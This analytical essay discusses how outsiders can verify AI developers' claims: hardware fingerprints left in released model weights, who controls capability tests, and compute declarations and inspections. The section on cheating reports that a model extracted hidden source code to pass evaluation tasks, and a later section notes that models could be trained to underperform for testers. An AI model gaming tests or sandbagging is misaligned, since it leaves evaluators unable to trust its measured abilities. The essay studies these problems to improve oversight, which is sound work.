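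Before training starts, software fills a model with random-looking numbers, which training then adjusts. They come from a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, called the seed. PyTorch, a widely used framework for building models, speeds up generating these numbers by dividing the work among many threads that run in parallel on the chip. The number of threads depends on how many processor cores the chip has.

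Two chips with different numbers of cores will arrange the same random numbers differently. *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (Kasanmascheff) gives DePue's simplified example, in which workers stand for cores. The first of 48 workers puts its numbers in positions 1, 49 and 97, while the first of 40 workers puts the same numbers in positions 1, 41 and 81.

Training overwrites most of a model's initial parameter values, but some survive. A language model has a row of numbers for every token in its vocabulary, including some tokens that never occur in the training data. Training may leave the rows for those unused tokens at their initial values. Other parameters keep a faint statistical resemblance to their initial values.

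DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and core layout for any that reproduced the surviving values. He calculated that, with so many attempts, the best accidental match should be about 8 standard deviations above what random variation normally produces. For the six models he linked to Blackwell, the strongest matches were between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it. He also tested each result on parameters he had left out of the search.

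### The results for DeepSeek and Moonshot

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which DeepSeek released in April 2026, provided the clearest evidence. DePue ran PyTorch on a Blackwell chip, the B300, and it exactly reproduced 445 of the 469 rows he had selected. A Hopper chip, the H100, reproduced none of the 469. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) adds that another 16 rows were very similar to the B300's output and that training had partly changed the remaining eight.

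For V3, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 failed, the reverse of the previous result. DeepSeek had used the same seed for both models, so the underlying numbers stayed the same while the arrangement changed, which makes the comparison unusually clean.

This fits DeepSeek's statement that it trained V3 on H800s, but it doesn't rule out the H100s that sceptics suspected it of using. The H800, the H200 and the main version of the H100 all leave the same fingerprint.

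DePue rented a GB200 to test Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026. The GB200 reproduced all 13 surviving rows that he tested. Chips such as the B200 and B300 have 148 active cores, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152. DePue matched the other four models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3.1-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash) to one of these two groups from their published parameters alone.

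He also applied the method to 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and the results matched the disclosures every time. This is good but not overwhelming evidence, since a method that was wrong 10% of the time would still have about an 8% chance of getting all 24 right. The tests on physical chips are more convincing, because it is very hard to see how a B300 could reproduce hundreds of rows exactly if the original numbers had come from a chip with a different layout.

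Not all Chinese developers appear to have switched to Blackwell. The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun had Hopper fingerprints. Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on specialized AI chips, and DePue found no Nvidia fingerprint in that model. This is only weak evidence for Meituan's claim, because he also found no fingerprint in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A missing fingerprint may only mean that the starting values didn't survive or came from different software.

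### From a fingerprint to a training run

The fingerprint identifies the kind of chip that produced the model's starting values. Producing those values takes very little computing, and a developer could do it on one kind of chip and train the model on another. Unemployment Labs acknowledges this and says only that the fingerprint supports the inference that the developer trained the model on Blackwell chips.

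The inference is still reasonable, because software normally creates the starting values on the chips used for training, as the first step of the job. A developer that had Blackwell chips would have little reason to create the starting values on them and then train on slower ones. But models sometimes have a mixed history. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code consists mostly of parameters from the Hopper period, with a small part that matches the B200 or B300. Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be K3 with further training, so the six models may represent only five large runs.

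DePue also had to rule out other chips with the same number of active cores. AMD's MI300X has 304 cores, and he showed that it produces the same layout when only 148 or 152 of them are active. He could exclude the MI300X for V4-Flash because Nvidia and AMD chips sometimes round numbers differently. Of 377 surviving values where the two would have given different answers, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. He couldn't run the same test on the other five models. But a developer would have no obvious reason to switch off about half the cores on every chip in a cluster, and the United States restricts exports of the MI300X to China.

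The number of chips is much less certain than their type. DePue estimated the compute for each run with the same formula as Epoch, then assumed that the chips ran at 35% of their rated speed for about two to three months. This gave 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for Kimi K3, with a wider range of 1,000 to 8,000. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell*, which appeared a day after the study, gives 4,500, so he may have revised his estimate. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* reports that the researchers were not confident in these estimates.

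The same calculation gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek reported. DePue presents this match as a check on his method. It is a fair check on the assumed speed, but it can't confirm DeepSeek's claim, because DeepSeek also supplied the number of training tokens used in the formula.

A model's parameters don't show where the chips were or who owned them. Fernholz, in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*, points out that the chips could have been in a foreign data center, and that Chinese companies have rented so much computing power abroad that they have driven a construction boom in Malaysia. Unlike renting, buying the chips through a foreign subsidiary may need a license, because the American requirement can also cover exports to companies outside China that have a Chinese parent. DePue's findings are therefore strong evidence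 that these developers had access to Blackwell chips, but they don't show that anyone broke the law.

### Who has checked the study

DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic independently verified his results, but he hasn't named them. Both companies compete with the Chinese developers, so anonymous support from their staff is weaker evidence than a public replication. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports that DePue's public code included data for only five sets of parameters as of 14 November, not including V4-Pro or K3.1-Pro. No outside group had yet repeated all the tests on physical chips. According to Kasanmascheff, DePue offers reviewers his scripts and test results on request.

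The study is still easier to trust than most claims about Chinese computing power, because anyone can download V4-Flash and rent a B300 to check the result. A false result would be easy to expose and would damage DePue's reputation.

DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had not commented in any of the sources The Vanguard reviewed. Their silence is weak evidence, because a company that had rented its chips legally might also prefer not to discuss its suppliers, especially if Washington was considering whether to cut them off.

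### Earlier allegations

Officials and journalists had said much the same before DePue published. The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was using several thousand Blackwell chips. According to The Decoder's summary, *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*, six people said the chips first went to Southeast Asian data centers as legal exports, and that Nvidia or one of its partners set them up there and checked that they worked. They said dealers then took the servers apart and smuggled them into China. Nvidia said it had no evidence of this.

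In February 2026 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, and that the chips were believed to be in Inner Mongolia. The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release* reports that the official would not say how DeepSeek had obtained them. The official offered no public evidence, so believing the claim meant trusting an anonymous source whose government was in a trade dispute with China.

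In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, made a similar accusation against Moonshot, this time under his own name. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) quotes him as saying that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He also accused it of distilling an Anthropic model. According to *White House* (Stan, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the accusations.

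DePue's results support the part of these allegations about chip type. The match is fairly specific for Moonshot, because Kimi K3's fingerprint is that of the GB200 or GB300, not the B200 or B300. The results provide no evidence on the claims about Thailand, Inner Mongolia or smuggling, which matter most for deciding whether anyone violated export controls.

The two DeepSeek models may have used chips from different sources. The smugglers in The Information's story reportedly preferred servers with eight chips because they are easier to move. V4-Flash's fingerprint matches the B200 and B300, which Nvidia sells in servers of that kind. V4-Pro's fingerprint matches the GB200 or GB300, which Nvidia mainly sells in racks of 72 chips. These racks would be much harder to smuggle, so DeepSeek may have rented them abroad. This is only a guess based on how the chips are packaged, but investigators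 could check it.

### How easily the traces could disappear

The official who spoke to Reuters expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of American chips before releasing its model. DeepSeek left the starting values in V4-Flash. It may have tried to remove every trace and missed them, but more likely nobody there had thought of them. Like the serial numbers on German tanks, the fingerprints were good evidence because their makers didn't expect an adversary to read them.

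Developers can easily defeat this method now that DePue has explained it. They could overwrite the rows for unused tokens before publishing a model, or generate the starting values on an older chip and then train on Blackwell. They could also plant a false fingerprint, since ordinary software can imitate the layout of any chip, as DePue's own search did. A developer with banned chips could then publish a model that appears to come from legal ones. In Jervis's terms, the fingerprint was close to an index of the chip that started the model, but is now a signal that anyone can send.

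Future models with Hopper fingerprints will therefore be poor evidence that their developers lack Blackwell chips. A Blackwell fingerprint will still be some evidence that a Chinese developer used Blackwell chips, because it has little reason to fake the use of restricted hardware. The method also doesn't work on closed models, so a developer can avoid it by keeping its parameters private. An inspector could learn more by re-running parts of the training, but would need the developer's records.

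DePue's decision to publish resembles the choices Green and Long describe between revealing a capability and keeping it secret. An intelligence agency that discovered the method would probably have kept it secret so that it could go on reading the fingerprints in each new release, but then it could not have shown the public its evidence. Publication didn't destroy the evidence in models already released, because people all over the world have copies of V4-Flash and Kimi K3, and the developers can't remove the starting values from those copies.

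## Testing claimed capabilities

A fingerprint in a model's parameters can indicate which chips a developer used, but not whether the model can write software or break into a network. Chip counts and spending don't show this either, because better methods can produce a more capable model with less compute. An observer has to examine a model's work to find out what it can do, and the strength of that evidence depends largely on who controls the test.

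### Who controls the test

A developer that scores its own model chooses the tasks, the number of attempts and whether to publish the result. In October 2025 the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that GPT-5 had only found existing papers that he had missed. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of the posts. Bloom could correct the claim within hours because it was about specific answers, which he could check in a way he could not have checked a percentage on a private test.

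The evidence is better when an outside organization runs the model on tasks the developer hasn't seen. The developer then can't pick the tasks or train on the answers, but the model it supplies for testing may differ from the one it sells. In December 2024 OpenAI said that o3, then unreleased, had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI had built the set with OpenAI's funding, and OpenAI had access to many of the problems. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got about 10%. OpenAI had tested a version that used much more computing on each question, and Epoch used a newer and larger set of problems. The two scores could therefore both be honest, but the first was not a reliable guide to how the released model would perform.

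Open access is better still, because sceptics can ask their own questions. This is especially true if the model is open-weight, because the developer of a closed model can change what it serves from week to week or block questions on dangerous subjects.

The developer has least control over an output that anyone can check without using the model, such as a proof or a working attack on software. Such an output can support a claim even about an unreleased model, but a single good one doesn't show how often the model fails or whether people helped.

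### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Even an honestly run outside test can give very different results for the same model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions that players must work out by trial and error. People can solve all of them. On 3 September 2026, the organization behind the test published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference came mainly from the harness. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also kept the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations, using features that OpenAI had designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for several levels of reasoning effort, including these four:

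| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With OpenAI's features, Astra scored 34 points higher at no reasoning effort than it did at maximum effort without them. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

The Standard score is the one to use for comparing developers. The higher score is more relevant to what a customer could get Astra to do, because the harness supplied memory, not answers. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement, gives only the 99.9% in its opening summary. Many news reports then compared it with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken the test with the Standard harness. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made this mistake too. That comparison makes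 Astra's score thirteen times Sol's, but with the same harness for both, it was eight times Sol's.

A high score also shows only how well a system does on the tasks in the test. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most real problems, and does not claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence.

### When the model cheats

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks, it found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

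| How METR treated the cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't regard any of the three estimates as robust. Counting the cheating as success overstates what Sol could do without cheating. The most cautious estimate, 11.3 hours, counts it as failure and may be too low, because Sol might have solved some of the tasks if it had not found a shortcut.

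METR did this work under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but notes that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. It also warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A reassuring report is somewhat weaker evidence if the developer could have blocked an alarming one.

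### Results that are hard to find but easy to check

A developer that won't let anyone use a model can still publish some of its output. This is good evidence if the output is hard to produce but easy to check. For example, finding the factors of 8,633 takes searching, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying 89 by 97. A developer with a capable model can produce such results cheaply, while a pretender would have to get them some other way, perhaps by hiring experts. The method can therefore meet Spence's separating condition.

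On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased model had largely written. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, they cover 372 groups of results. OpenAI says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service.

Some of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have one. For these results, readers don't have to trust OpenAI or the model about the reasoning, but they still have to check that the Lean statement means the same as the manuscript's and that nobody had proved it before. Lean would not have caught the mistake about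 the Erdős problems, because the solutions GPT-5 found may well have been correct.

Human readers have to check the remaining 58%. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Infobae says outside experts spotted the error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit. A company representative told Retraction Watch, which tracks withdrawn papers, that OpenAI had released about half of the results without fully verifying them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones.

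Some manuscripts are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favorite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it out. A proof that experts can't follow is hard to check, so without a Lean version it is little better as evidence than an announcement. The same writer asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results, and the reply was that it was "a serious hallucination". This is weak evidence against the result, since a weaker model may fail to follow a stronger model's work.

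Outside review has been slow. When International Business Times published *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* in October, the independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings. The mathematicians whom Infobae quoted in late November had looked at individual papers, not the whole collection.

OpenAI also chose what to publish. It gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and released the results it considered significant. The 9% obtained by dividing 372 by 4,000 is not a success rate, because a group can answer several problems and OpenAI left out lesser results. Sutherland wants the company to publish the problems its model failed to solve. An earlier challenge, First Proof, avoided this difficulty by having outside mathematicians set ten problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) covers an internal model's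 attempts at all ten, though OpenAI concedes that judging them takes expert review.

### Who found the proof

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations for moving fluids can break down. OpenAI said the model behind them was "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". Quanta Magazine reports that a check in Lean, a proof-checking program, gave mathematicians confidence in the result. But Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had also been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. The Lean check can't settle the dispute, because the proof would be valid whoever had the ideas.

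Buckmaster and Alpöge also alleged that OpenAI used about $15 million worth of computing power on the problem. If so, the proof is stronger evidence of what the company can do with an enormous effort than of what the model does routinely.

Secret human help is a much less plausible explanation for the October manuscripts. OpenAI would have needed specialists in many fields to solve problems their colleagues could not, without claiming credit. The collection is therefore better evidence of the model's ability than any single proof in it, even though a fair number of the proofs may be wrong.

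### Sealed evidence

Some outputs are too dangerous to publish. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) claimed in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic's new model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unfixed, so publishing them would have helped attackers.

Carlini and colleagues described a few flaws the model had found that developers had already fixed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine over the network. Anyone can run the old version and see whether it crashes. Previously unknown flaws are also a better test than known ones, because the model can't have memorized them.

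Anthropic used hash commitments for some of the unfixed flaws. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Anyone who has the file can calculate the string, but in practice nobody can work backwards from the string to the file, or find a second file that gives the same string. A company can therefore publish the string now and the file later, and readers can run the function on the file to check that the result matches the published string.

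Anthropic's April post contains 15 of these strings, for flaws and for programs that exploit them. The company promised to publish each file within 135 days after reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. Until then, the strings prove very little, and Carlini and colleagues concede in a footnote that the files "could be empty". Publishing a string takes almost no effort, so it works only as a tied-hands signal, meaning the company would be embarrassed later if it couldn't produce the file. Even a matching file would prove only that Anthropic knew of the flaw when it published the string, not that the model found it without help.

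One of the sealed flaws was in a program that runs virtual machines and is written in a memory-safe language, which is designed to prevent this kind of error. Anthropic's public dashboard now lists a flaw in Firecracker, which fits that description. The two flaws may be the same, but a reader would need to check the original file against the string from April to confirm it.

Anthropic has since used the method on a much larger scale. As of 2 November, Anthropic (2026) lists 7,349 hash commitments for flaws found by Mythos Preview and other Claude models. By then, its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94.2% of those reviewed as real. Anthropic engaged the firms and prioritizes the most serious findings, so the rate may not hold for the unreviewed candidates.

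The 629 flaws that maintainers had fixed are better evidence, although they are only 12% of the 5,087 that Anthropic had reported. Maintainers don't work for Anthropic and have little reason to fix code that isn't broken. Anthropic calls the number of fixes the more reliable measure, but a slow one.

The security analyst Patrick Garrity examined the ledger about three weeks after it opened and, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, reported only 27 fixed flaws and another ten that Anthropic had not revealed although its 90-day deadline had passed. In several cases the fix seemed to predate Anthropic's report, so somebody else may have found the flaw first. The ledger has grown a great deal since then, and Anthropic later lowered some of its totals after finding that many reports were duplicates.

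The ledger's dates are its weak point. Kalzumeus, a software blog, advises readers to compare a file with a hash that its author posted somewhere nobody can edit. Anthropic keeps the ledger on its own website and takes the "date committed" from its own records, and it says this date can be earlier than the date it calculated or first listed the hash. Outsiders can rely only on the date when someone else saved a copy. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) promises never to remove a hash, and withdrawn entries stay visible, so a bluffer couldn't quietly delete commitments it was unable to honor.

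### A government tests Mythos Preview

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran its own tests of Mythos Preview. In one set, the model had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on these 73% of the time, with five attempts per task and up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

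Real attacks require many such steps in a row, so AISI also built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 on average, and no earlier model had finished. With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

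The simulated network was in some ways easier to attack than a real one. It had no defenders, and the test didn't penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them, and can't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI has less reason than Anthropic to flatter the model, and it published the model's failures along with its successes. But AISI mostly measured whether the model could carry out an attack in an environment AISI had built, while Anthropic's boldest claims were about finding unknown flaws in browsers and operating systems. AISI's results make Anthropic's claims more believable but don't directly confirm them. The fixes on the dashboard are closer to what Anthropic claimed.

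### People behind the software

Unlike AISI and METR, customers of an app often can't be sure that a model is doing the work. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud. Nate promised to complete purchases in any online shop with one tap, and Saniger, who raised more than $40 million, told investors that AI did this. According to the prosecutors, contractors in the Philippines and elsewhere filled in the forms by hand, and the true rate of automation was effectively zero. These are allegations, and a court may see the facts differently.

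Anyone could use the app and check that their order arrived, but if the allegations are true, this would not have exposed the company, because a person can fill in an order form about as well as a machine. An investor could have learned more by placing a thousand orders at once in the middle of the night and timing them. Saniger also allegedly restricted access to the company's internal automation figures, which an investor could have insisted on seeing.

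### Why a failed test proves little

A genuine success shows that a model has an ability, but a failure may be due to the harness, the budget or the tester's lack of skill. Tests therefore give much better lower limits on capability than upper ones.

GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 shows how a test can understate what a model can do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. Sol solved all six levels with a harness that kept its reasoning and condensed long conversations. Someone who had only the leaderboard would have concluded that the game was far beyond Sol. OpenAI had an obvious interest in finding a better harness, but a tester who wants to know the most a model can do should also look for one.

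Mythos Preview also failed AISI's second network simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems. AISI warned that this didn't necessarily show weakness with such systems, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching them. A month later, AISI tested a newer version of the model, which completed "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts and "The Last Ones" in six, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). This doesn't prove that the first version could have done it, since the model had changed. But it would have been a mistake to treat the April failure as a limit on what attackers could soon do.

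A test can also miss a capability by chance. A model that succeeds in 26% of its attempts will still fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time, but an attacker who can make a hundred attempts needs only one success. Token limits can likewise lead a test to understate what a model can do. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on its networks, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit.

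A developer that wants to avoid restrictions could also give testers an older version or train the model to do badly on certain subjects. Ordinary safeguards can lower scores unintentionally, because a model that refuses to write an attack scores the same as one that can't. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of Sol, presumably to avoid this. METR still relied partly on test scores from OpenAI when it judged that Sol was not far ahead of other models. Setting an upper limit on a model's capabilities will usually require this kind of cooperation from the developer, or evaluators who work inside the company.

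### Military systems

Armed forces rarely offer outsiders any of this evidence. In August 2020 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, broadcast a simulated dogfight in which a small company's software beat an experienced F-16 pilot five times out of five. But the simulation gave the software exact information about its opponent's position, which a real aircraft wouldn't have. In April 2024 the US Air Force and DARPA disclosed that in 2023 software had flown a modified F-16 against a piloted one in mock dogfights in the air. They declined to say which aircraft had won. A rival could infer that the software flew well enough for the Air Force to risk an aircraft and the safety pilots on board, but not that it would win a fight.

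A state could in principle use hash commitments to prove that it has a secret cyber capability. It could publish a hash for each flaw it knew about in a rival's software, then later reveal a few of the flaws to show that the rest were probably genuine. But the rival would then repair the revealed flaws, and might find others while looking for the rest. Anthropic didn't have this problem when it revealed the flaws it had found, because it wanted people to fix them.

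## Declarations and inspections: what regulators and rival states can check

Outsiders can photograph data centers, count chip sales and test released models without the owner's help. A law or treaty can require the owner to declare its resources and let inspectors check them. Regulators have begun to collect some declarations from AI developers. Checks between states so far exist mostly as designs, some of which researchers have worked out in detail.

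### What developers have to report

Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer that uses more than 10²⁵ operations to train a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. By DeepSeek's own figures, DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which would put it well below the threshold.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 describe the same two ways to estimate training compute that Epoch AI used for V3, one based on the chips and the other on parameters and training tokens. The developer may choose any method it believes is accurate to within 30%. A developer that reported 8 × 10²⁴ operations could therefore have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold, and still be within the tolerance.

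Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model through an interface, examine its source code, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers should be enough to catch a developer whose documents contradict each other or whose model is much larger than it declared. But the Act's rules for these models include no provision for counting chips or reading power meters, so the Commission takes the running time and the number of training tokens largely on trust. The Act also exempts systems built only for military or national security purposes, the ones a rival state would most want to know about.

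California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they assess catastrophic risks. The law forbids materially false statements about such risks, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and it protects employees who report dangers. It doesn't require developers to disclose a compute figure or hire an independent auditor. The state will probably learn of a false statement only if an employee reports it or something goes wrong.

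In September 2026 some leading developers pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company. They could see unreleased models, internal test scores and perhaps the schedule of jobs on a cluster, so they could notice if a developer gave other testers a weaker model than its best. But they can vouch only for what the company lets them see, and a company can drop a voluntary pledge more easily than a legal obligation.

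### Four things an inspector would have to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider a harder case, in which a government may be helping its companies deceive a foreign inspector. They cover only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. The government first declares its large clusters and what it used them for, and the inspector then has four tasks.

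| What the inspector must establish | Main technical methods | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The declared work really happened | Re-running random pieces of it; records signed by the chips | Fakes designed to pass the test |
| The declared models and data follow the agreed rules | Tests on computers that both sides trust | Such computers would have to be built and secured |
| The declared clusters did no other large job | Network taps; power sensors | Imprecise readings |
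| No large clusters are undeclared | Chip registries and inspections | Chips sold before the registry began |

An inspector needs to complete only some of these tasks to confirm that a state can train a particular model, but all four to confirm that it has done nothing more. A state that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest check. If the inspector has a 95% chance of catching a false declaration but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden cluster, the state will hide a cluster, and the scheme will have only about a 20% chance of catching the violation.

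### Re-running random pieces of a training run

Developers save copies of a model's parameters, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. To check a declared run, an inspector can pick a checkpoint at random, repeat the training from there with the declared data and code, and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint.

Checking a small random sample of a declared run's pieces can expose a large lie. If a tenth of the pieces are false, the chance that 30 random ones all look genuine is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. But a cheat could join parts of two real runs and declare them as one. In a run with 1,000 pieces, only the piece at the join would be false, and a random sample of 30 would have a 3% chance of including it. Baker and colleagues therefore also want every piece checked with tests that take little compute, such as a search for sudden jumps in the parameters.

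A cheat might also work backwards from a model it obtained some other way, designing data or starting values that appear to produce it. This becomes much harder if the inspector can confirm that the starting values and the order of the data were random. The inspector can also check whether the model at each checkpoint fits its most recent training data especially well, as it should if the training record is real. Researchers have tested these defenses only a little. Shuffling the data also doesn't work when the model generates its own data during training, which is common when developers train models to reason.

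Honest results may not match exactly, because different types of chips round numbers differently, and even the same chip can vary slightly between runs. In some experiments, these differences were small compared with the signs of cheating.

An inspector with the checkpoints and data could have confirmed the number of training tokens that DeepSeek reported for V3. The number of chips would have needed a separate check, because re-running the calculation doesn't show how many machines shared it.

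### Network taps, power sensors and the chips themselves

A network tap copies a random sample of the data that passes between servers or chips. The chips in a large training run constantly exchange data in patterns that depend on the model, so an undeclared job should produce traffic that doesn't fit the declaration. A tap between individual chips would provide the most information, but manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware to fit one. A tap farther away captures less of the traffic. If the traffic is encrypted, the inspector also needs the key.

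Sensors for power draw or temperature are simpler, and inspectors could fit them to existing data centers, but the readings are hard to interpret. An AI chip's utilization can be anywhere from under 1% to about 90%, and inspectors can't easily work it out from power draw, because a chip also uses electricity to move data and while idle. The most precise version would need a sensor for every chip, which means millions of sensors worldwide. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

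Each chip could also keep its own records and sign them with a key that only it holds. This would give the inspector the most detail, but only if the owner can't tamper with the chip. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 flaws in its own technologies for this kind of protection and those of its competitor AMD. Replacing insecure hardware would be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

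They conclude that states could eventually have several largely independent checks, but that a cheat could probably evade the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, likewise finds that most of the methods need years of research. Scher and Thiergart found one design more promising, a secure processor attached to each AI chip that could compare the chip's memory contents with the declared job. They thought engineers could design and test a version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

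Funders had put little money into the problem. According to Baker and colleagues, one funder granted $4.1 million in 2024 for research on devices of this kind, and another expected to give $2–10 million in 2025 for a wider group of hardware methods. Together these come to at most $14.1 million, less than 0.04% of Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of a one-gigawatt data center.

### Adding up a cluster's operations

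Compute accounting means checking that the declared uses of a cluster add up to everything its chips could have done. Suppose a state declares 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second. The inspector concludes from the sensors that they ran at 40% of their peak for 90 days. The total is

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × (90 × 86,400) × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations

The state declares that it trained one model with 100 billion active parameters on 33 trillion tokens. That takes 2.0 × 10²⁵ operations by the usual formula, and the inspector confirms the declared training run by re-running random pieces of it. This leaves 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations unexplained, enough to train a second model above the European threshold.

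The state might reply that its chips did some of the work twice. Training uses the intermediate results of the prediction step to calculate how each parameter should change. Storing all these results takes a lot of memory, so engineers often discard some and recalculate them later. The sensors detect these repeated operations, but the formula leaves them out. If repetition added 50% to the declared run, the run would account for 3.0 × 10²⁵ operations, leaving almost none unexplained.

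The inspector should not accept this without further explanation. The prediction step accounts for only two of the formula's six operations, so repeating all of it once would add 33%, not 50%. With 33%, the run would account for 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, leaving about 4.4 × 10²⁴ unexplained. That is below the European threshold, but more than DeepSeek says it needed for V3. The inspector can also check the declared code to see what it repeats, then run it on the same type of chip. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties could agree in advance on a maximum amount of repetition. The maximum could even be zero, though this would make training considerably less efficient.

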